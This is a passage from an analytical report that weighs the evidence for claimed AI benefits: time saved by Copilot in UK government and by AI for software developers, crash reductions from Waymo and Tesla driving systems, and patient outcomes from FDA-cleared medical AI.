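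The result is close to the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey, but the main weakness of both figures is that users had to guess how long work would have taken without Copilot. The diaries also came mostly from enthusiasts. Roughly 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the staff picked at random.

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were much less accurate. They were slower and did worse at data analysis in Excel, although data analysis was one of the larger savings in the diaries. Emails took about seven and a half minutes with or without Copilot. With two or three people in each group, one slow worker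 could account for any of these differences. The department concluded that the sessions showed "similar trends" to the diaries and that bias had therefore been small, but a sample this small, with two conflicting results out of four, doesn't support that conclusion.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but it collected little data on productivity, which "was not a key aim of the evaluation". It had a comparison group only for the observed tasks, plus a discussion with six non-users, who had noticed no improvement in their colleagues' productivity. The result still matters to anyone deciding whether to buy Copilot, but the department's own blog post about the evaluation, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), omits it.

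The department had assigned about 300 licences at random, so it could have run a small randomised trial at little extra cost by comparing the staff who received them with similar staff who were not drawn.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) did compare users with non-users, and its headline finding is a saving of 19 minutes a day. The department surveyed 1,716 of its 3,549 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences, chosen to match the licence holders by grade and business area. This is the strongest design of the three, and the department fixed its analysis plan before collecting data, so it could not pick the most flattering model afterwards. But licences had gone to people who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and the department did not survey staff before the trial began.

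The estimated saving depends heavily on whether the analysts adjust for interest in AI. The estimate is 10 minutes with no adjustments, and 11 or 12 after adjusting for grade, age, sex, job and health. It rises to 19 when they adjust for interest in AI. They attribute this rise to AI enthusiasts spending longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's effect in the raw comparison.

That could be true, but staff reported their interest in AI after months of using Copilot, which may itself have changed their interest. Suppose Copilot turns some indifferent staff into enthusiasts. The adjustment then compares these converts with non-users who were keen all along. If people who were keen all along do spend longer on such tasks, the comparison will overstate the time Copilot saves. Surveying staff about their interest before the trial would have avoided this problem.

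The 19-minute figure also seems to be the average saving per task, although most readers will take it for the total. The department estimated savings for eight tasks, from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155, or more than two and a half hours a day. That total is hard to believe, because only 30% of the department's users said they saved more than an hour a day. Applying the Government Digital Service's method to their answers gives an average of about 37 minutes. One of the eight estimates is a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task that took longer with Copilot in the other department's diaries. The two groups may have differed in how much of this work they did, or in how they filled in the survey.

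Copilot probably saved many of these civil servants some time, particularly on drafting and summarising. None of the three evaluations measured how much, and all of them describe the product in late 2024 and early 2025, when its models were far weaker than today's.

### Developers' beliefs and the clock

Nobody timed the civil servants, which matters because people can misjudge their own savings. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this on software developers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but the tasks where AI was allowed had taken 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

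People still cite this result as evidence that AI slows programmers down. It was a fair finding about 16 people using the tools of early 2025, but it is now out of date. It still shows that skilled people who had just done the work could be wrong even about whether they had saved or lost time.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR 2026). For the original developers, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so the data alone don't establish a gain.

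METR nevertheless thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

A made-up example shows how much withholding tasks from an experiment can change the measured saving. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining eight falls from 80 hours to 70, and the measured saving is 12.5%. If she withholds all four, the measured saving is zero.

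Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who would otherwise have accepted working without AI. Some developers abandoned tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long a task had taken. The quality of the finished code also differed between the two conditions, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

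The argument for a larger gain is plausible, but it relies on developers being right about which tasks AI would speed up, and METR's first study found that they judged such things poorly. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a survey answer, though, because the developer gives up income. It could also mean that developers find working with AI more pleasant, which is a different kind of benefit. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025, and is redesigning the experiment.

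Since then, AI agents have started to do whole tasks on their own, and AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

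These figures are good evidence that agents can now do work that would have taken a skilled person a morning, but they can't be converted directly into time saved. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, presumably choosing ones an agent has a decent chance of finishing, so 46% is not the share of all research that agents could do. People also have to spend time identifying the 54% that fail. The agents are also expensive. OpenAI says the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. OpenAI also counts lines of code changed and experiments run, but these are surrogate outcomes that could rise a lot without the research going any faster.

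METR has also studied AI development at Anthropic from inside the company. According to AP (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's independent judgement is worth more than the company's own, but nobody outside can check it. A doubling in a company's pace is also different from the time a programmer saves on a task.

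The later evidence makes it very likely that AI now speeds up a good deal of software work. The size of the speedup is less certain than it was when developers would still agree to work without AI.

### Counting output, hours and pay

Some jobs, such as customer support, produce records that let researchers measure AI's effect without relying on workers' estimates. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies to customers' messages. The researchers used company records of how many problems each agent resolved per hour to compare agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

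Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. This is probably because the system was trained on the best agents' conversations, so beginners had much more to learn from it than they did. The company did not assign access at random in the main roll-out, but the researchers could compare each agent's record before and after, and the difference appeared when the assistant was introduced. This is one of the best-supported benefit claims for AI at work, but it comes from one company using an early language model, in a job made up of short, countable tasks.

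Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, sells software called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. When it launched the product in 2024, Axon advertised savings of roughly an hour of paperwork a day, based on trials at police agencies. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial that covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers at a medium-sized department. The trial found no significant difference in how long reports took with and without the software.

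The trial may have found no time saving because officers still have to read a draft, correct it and add anything missing from the camera's audio, and because many police reports are short to begin with. A saving as large as Axon advertised should have been visible in 755 reports, although a small one might not have been. Departments that write longer reports or use newer versions of the software might do better. But the trial is much better evidence than Axon's claim, because it had a comparison group and measured how long officers took.

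For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to change, including software development, teaching and customer support. They linked the answers to administrative records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or about 13 minutes in a 7.5-hour day. The researchers compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. They found little change in pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

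The reported 3% saving could still be real. If workers got more done in the same hours for the same salary, their employers would benefit, but these records would not show it. The Danish data also stop in 2024, before agents could take on whole tasks. The study does show that chatbots had not, by then, noticeably shortened the working week or raised pay in these jobs.

### What happens to a saved minute

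When a support agent finishes a conversation early, the next customer is already waiting, so the time saved almost always becomes extra output that a manager can see. Little of a civil servant's work comes from a queue like this. Someone who finishes a briefing 20 minutes early may start the next one, polish the first or take a break. According to the Government Digital Service, it "was not possible to identify how time saved was spent".

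The departments asked staff how they used the time they saved. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who answered the question said they put it into other work, and about 60% said they used some of it to improve quality or plan ahead. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk. Some of these uses are valuable, but an employer cannot add up their benefits.

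Saved time can also become extra work for somebody else. If an official drafts a paper in half the time but it comes out twice as long, the extra time her readers spend on it offsets part of the saving. Errors in the draft also take up the time of whoever checks it. A survey of licence holders alone will miss both effects. The Department for Business and Trade corrected for some of the extra work that users made for themselves, and those corrections alone removed more than half of the reported saving.

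Bottlenecks can also prevent time saved on one task from getting the whole job done sooner. If a policy needs a minister's approval, writing the first draft a day faster will not make the policy ready sooner unless drafting was causing the delay. The same is true of writing code faster when the software has to wait for review.

Lower costs are even harder to achieve. If each person saves 26 minutes a day, a team of 17 saves about one full-time job's worth of work, but the salary bill doesn't change and the employer also pays for 17 licences. To save money, a manager would have to remove a post and divide its work among the other 16 people, which is possible only if they can do that job and their spare minutes come in usable blocks. Cutting overtime or leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier. The figure of 1,130 people in the government's announcement therefore describes capacity, and the announcement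 gives no example of a department that used it to do more or spend less.

Copilot can also have benefits that measures of time saved don't capture. A user with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade that meetings had become less exhausting because, with Copilot taking notes, they could look away for a moment without worrying about missing the point. Users with dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder described similar relief in both departments. The statistical support is thin. The Department for Business and Trade ran 14 tests on health conditions and disabilities, and three were significant at the 90% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. But the interviews are consistent with each other, and the benefit they describe would be worth having even if it saved no time.

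## How strong is the evidence that driverless cars reduce crashes?

Crashes are easier to count than saved minutes, and US regulators require companies that run driverless cars to report them. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive. Several outsiders have tested Waymo's claim that it prevents crashes using these data.

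### Waymo's figures and its human benchmark

In September 2026 Waymo published results for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. The results cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo gives.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, same distance (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
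|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The human column estimates how often human drivers would have crashed if they had driven Waymo's miles. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because its own figures cover only ordinary streets. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

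Waymo makes one further adjustment, to injury crashes only. Federal researchers estimate that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that the robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures show, because so many human crashes go unreported. But the 82% figure already adjusts for unreported crashes.

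Measuring crashes per mile matters because Waymo's fleet is growing fast. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while the number per mile fell.

Waymo's own researchers led the papers that the method comes from. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million. Both appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo still has an interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage by area, its benchmark rates and the identifier of each crash, so a sceptic can redo the calculation.

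### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called it some of the strongest evidence yet. IIHS paid for the work itself but had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) took its crash data from the Standing General Order, under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact. The study began with 1,692 records from all companies for July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several reports on one crash, so the records described 977 separate incidents. The study excluded 239 that happened off public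 roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. It also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

Of those, 372 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 83% higher, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the companies had to report scratches that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police.

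The researchers therefore read every description and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported the incident to the police. They ignored the company name on the car's side and any damage to its expensive sensors. The answer was yes if an airbag had deployed, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed cases where all three disagreed. They judged 25 of Waymo's driverless crashes reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted all 64.

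Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million miles in that period, so the rate is

64 / 49.96 ≈ 1.28 crashes per million miles,

which is 68% below the human rate. The human figure rests on some 900,000 crashes, so nearly all the random error comes from the 64. The standard error of the logarithm of a count of 64 is 1/√64, or 0.125. A 95% interval therefore runs from the rate divided by 1.28 to the rate multiplied by 1.28 (e^(1.96 × 0.125) ≈ 1.28, which matches the rate itself only by coincidence). That gives between 1.00 and 1.64 crashes per million miles, or 60% to 75% fewer than human drivers.

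This interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in reading the descriptions, which the companies wrote. Crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, as Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, but the sorting would have to be very wrong to remove the difference. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, the researchers would have had to wrongly reject 139 of the 308 incidents they excluded. Across all companies, 16% of rejected incidents showed some sign of police involvement. Adding back the same share of Waymo's would bring its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would put Waymo 88% below the human rate.

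The results varied a lot by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash, Waymo would have had 48% fewer than human drivers there. The San Francisco figure is more informative because it is based on 25 crashes, but the data are still consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 56%.

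### How 68% and 95% can both be right

The percentages refer to crashes of different severity. IIHS counted any crash serious enough to call the police about, and nobody was hurt in two-thirds of Waymo's 64 crashes. The 95% figure covers only crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while its cars had 15. Human drivers would have had an estimated 169 rear-end injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had 88, nearly half of all their injury crashes. A car that never speeds or looks at a phone can avoid running a red light, but it can't do much to stop another driver from hitting it from behind while it is stopped. If being hit from behind tends to cause milder injuries than a collision at an intersection,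 the reduction should be larger for serious injuries than for crashes in general.

The periods also differ. The IIHS data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo's cars have since driven more than four times as many miles, on newer software. The 95% figure depends on only three crashes, so random variation alone would allow a reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves out cases in which it could not get the police report in time, and two additional serious crashes would lower the figure to 91%.

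The two sources differ most in their benchmarks. Waymo counts about two and a half times as many injury crashes per mile as the IIHS study does, both for its own cars and for human drivers. It is therefore partly a coincidence that they report similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% in the IIHS study and 82% by Waymo's count. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| | Human drivers, IIHS | The same, adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars, by its own count |
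|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS one after that adjustment. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, so Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had, so the 82% depends heavily on that city's benchmark. The difference in benchmarks also explains why, among large cities, Waymo does best in San Francisco by its own figures, with 90%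 fewer injury crashes, and worst there in the IIHS study.

Waymo shows a reduction in injury crashes under each benchmark here, but the size of the reduction varies. With 1.87 as the San Francisco benchmark, the overall reduction falls from 82% to 71%. With IIHS's unadjusted human rates, it is still 53%, even though that comparison counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the human crashes reported to police.

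### Empty cars

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, on its way to a passenger or a charger. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. An empty car has no occupants to hurt, so the same collision is less likely to become an injury crash.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars affect the injury comparison, using driverless crashes from every company that reports to NHTSA. About 52% of those crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. Leaving out the empty cars shrinks the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash hurts someone by about 42%. The total safety benefit does not necessarily shrink by the same share, because it also depends on how many crashes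 there are.

A rough correction to the IIHS figures shows the effect on the injury rate. Counting crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes, 6 of the 31 empty cars and 15 of the 33 occupied ones were in a crash that hurt somebody. Had the empty cars' crashes hurt people as often as the others, the total would have been 29 instead of 21. The reduction compared with human drivers, counted the same way, would fall from 75% to 66%. (Trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed, so this correction is crude.)

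Waymo's airbag data are its best answer to the concern that empty cars and unreported crashes skew the comparison with human drivers. The airbags in its cars deploy even when no one is inside, and the rate of crashes that deploy them is 82% below the human benchmark, with no adjustment for unreported crashes.

Crash rates per mile also don't account for any extra driving that robotaxis cause, such as miles driven empty. If robotaxis drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, and each trip replaced one in a private car, injury crashes per trip would fall by 64% instead of 82%. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi could add crashes. Waymo does not publish separate mileage for empty and occupied cars, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly.

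### What can be learned without mileage

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported to the police, but without its mileage we can't tell whether its crash rate was high or low. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report that crash fully, which shows that the federal data also depend on operators' honesty.

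Because mileage data are missing, Jang looks at what types of crashes driverless cars have instead of how often they crash. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the types that NHTSA uses for human crashes, and Jang compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how serious an incident had to be to count. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, usually on a left turn, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model could have missed some turning crashes.

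The mix of crash types cannot show whether driverless cars are safer, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Rear-end crashes are more informative. In a two-car rear-end crash, one driver hits and the other is hit, so the two are equally common for human drivers overall. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were rear-ended.

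A car that brakes abruptly could produce the same ratio by being hit more often. The IIHS study is some evidence against this, because other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The pattern also held when Jang left out the operator with the most crashes, but so few cases remained that other companies' cars might be anywhere from about twice as good as human drivers to much better than that.

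Insurance claims can be compared without interpreting crash descriptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries, which was 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. These are liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes that someone else caused. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be about 70%. Swiss Re adds expertise, but the study is not fully independent, because Waymo published it and four of its six authors also worked on Waymo's crash papers.

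### Deaths, new roads and other drivers

Waymo's record is still too short to show directly how many deaths its cars prevent. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. Waymo had at most three, because its three serious crashes include any fatal ones. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Because serious injuries fell, deaths probably fell too, but not necessarily by the same percentage.

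The comparison also leaves out a good deal of driving. Analysts have objected that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures exclude freeways, where human drivers in the IIHS cities had 22% of their police-reported crashes, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Jang modelled how an insurer should price Waymo's risk in each city and found that the city's own record should get only 12% to 46% of the weight, with the rest going to records from the other cities. Risk is harder to judge in a city where Waymo has no record yet, and each software release changes the system that drives the cars.

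Critics can also object that the average human driver is too lenient a benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers, people reading messages and old cars without automatic braking. A robotaxi could crash less than that average and still crash more than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Car age explains little of the difference. When the Swiss Re study compared Waymo with recent models, it still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has good enough mileage data on sober drivers or taxi drivers to compare them with robotaxis. The right benchmark depends on who would otherwise be driving. The average is too lenient if that is a careful professional, and probably too strict if it is someone who has been drinking.

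An average can also hide a fault in one kind of situation. In 2026 federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The IIHS study has too few crashes with pedestrians or cyclists to be useful here. Waymo's larger dataset has 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. This makes a general problem with pedestrians very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a problem near schools.

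Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association defends driverless cars in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, arguing that people have expected them to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. This is a good argument against banning robotaxis just because they sometimes crash, but it supports expansion only where someone keeps measuring the results. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading every crash description by hand will soon be impractical, and the institute's researchers want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location.

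The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it is weak for driverless cars in general. Companies currently choose whether to publish their mileage, and those with poor records have good reason not to, which creates something like publication bias.

The total benefit so far is also modest because the fleet is small. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

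### Tesla's comparison group

Tesla makes similar claims for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes but still needs a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's finance chief said in July 2025 that a car using FSD was 10 times safer. Since November 2025 the company has claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, or about 85% fewer.

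Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for a Reuters investigation of these figures (republished in Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them milder. When a former NHTSA statistician redid the earlier comparison using airbag crashes on both sides, the factor of 10 fell to about three. If the same correction applies to the newer figure, it falls from seven to a little over two.

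Tesla's comparison is still between Teslas averaging 4.1 years old and a national fleet averaging 12.8 years, most of which lacks recent safety features. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA requires a report if the system was on within 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, the crash would not appear in Tesla's figures. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens.

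Tesla acknowledges that its estimate of the US average has limitations, and argues that the best comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and off. This is reasonable because both groups have the same sensors and similar safety features. It also shows a much smaller benefit than the comparison with the US average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calculated from Tesla's figures that cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. That is about 44% fewer collisions per mile.

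Even the 44% could be a selection effect, because drivers decide when to switch FSD on. Suppose there is one crash per ten million easy miles and five per ten million hard miles, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, FSD will have 1.4 crashes per ten million miles and manual driving 3.0, so FSD would appear to prevent 53% of crashes even though it prevents none. The bias could run the other way if people tend to turn FSD on when they are tired or drunk, and Koopman notes anecdotal reports of drunk drivers doing so. He concludes that a fair comparison might find FSD either safer or more dangerous than manual driving.

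In July 2026, Tesla claimed that FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving in five EU countries. According to zecar, the data covered less than four months and began in each country on the date regulators approved the system, so FSD and manual driving were compared in the same places over the same period. But drivers chose when to use FSD, so they may have used it more on easy roads. Tesla's European safety dashboard, *Article 39*, also reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities with no safety-critical events. Fixed routes avoid that problem, but the tests don't show how often ordinary owners crash while supervising FSD.

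## What do trials show about medical AI?

For most AI systems authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), there is no public evidence that they help patients, even though doctors have tested treatments in randomised trials since the 1940s. Many kinds of medical software need FDA permission before they go on sale in the United States, so a hospital might assume that an authorised system has been shown to help patients.

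Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome, and three measured things like speed of work. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

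### What FDA clearance requires

Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, meaning that the new device has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. For image-reading software, tests on stored images can be enough. The older device may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a chain of products can go on sale without a trial in patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Of these, 668 came through the 510(k) route, and only six reported a randomised trial.

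Some devices can reasonably go without a trial of patient outcomes. If a program measures the volume of a heart on a scan and gets the same answer as a technician, a trial that counted deaths would be expensive and probably teach us nothing. The lack of trials matters more for software meant to change doctors' decisions.

The census also undercounts trials, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found them through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries of each device and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They seem to have missed MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 participants. MASAI tested Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes is authorised by the FDA, but the census lists no trial conducted in a single country outside the US. The census's title therefore overstates the finding, which is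 that few devices have a patient-outcome trial that can be traced through FDA records.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out that a missing trial doesn't show that a device is useless. Manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. The census had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show whether AI devices lack trials more often than other medical equipment does. Hospitals still have very little published evidence on whether a given product helps patients.

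### Accuracy on somebody else's patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to catch early. Epic's patient-record software, used in much of the American hospital system, includes a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported in its documents that the model had an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

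Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites this result as an example of a failure that went unnoticed in routine use. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would have caught about 23 of 70 cases while raising alerts for 180 patients, so staff would have had to check nearly eight people to find one with sepsis.

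Abulibdeh and colleagues cite these figures as a warning about AI devices, but Epic had sold the model without FDA clearance, so the figures are not evidence of how well clearance works. They are also out of date, because Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. Training on local records should help with the problem Wong and colleagues found, but it also means that each hospital runs a slightly different model, so a good result in Michigan would be weaker evidence that the model works in Ohio.

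A buyer can deal with this before paying by testing several companies' products on the same records from its own patients, while withholding the correct answers from the companies. Eye screening is the best example. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph patients' eyes and trained graders check the photographs for damage. Several companies sell AI to do some of the grading.

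In the trial that supported its application to the FDA, one such system caught 87.2% of cases among 900 people with diabetes and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, according to Sánchez. But Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans and found that the share of cases caught ranged from 51% to 86%. A clinic relying on marketing brochures could have chosen a system at either end of that range. Clinics can't use the paper to choose a better one because it doesn't name the systems.

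The later British evaluation found much better systems. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial products on about 1.2 million images from the screening programme in north-east London. The products flagged between 84% and 99% of patients who might need treatment, and at least 96% of those with moderate to severe damage. The two evaluations used different patients and definitions, so the improvement is not entirely due to better software. There may also be a selection effect, because most of the 25 eligible companies did not take part.

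In screening for retinal damage, accuracy is an unusually good surrogate for patient benefit. Doctors already know that treating damaged retinas in time saves sight, and the AI would do a job that human graders do now. If it catches as many cases without sending many more healthy people for further checks, patients should do at least as well as before. If it also costs less, a health service could reasonably buy it on that evidence and monitor the results. Accuracy is weaker evidence of benefit for a sepsis alert, which helps patients only if someone notices it, believes it and does something they would not have done anyway.

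### Warnings that doctors may or may not use

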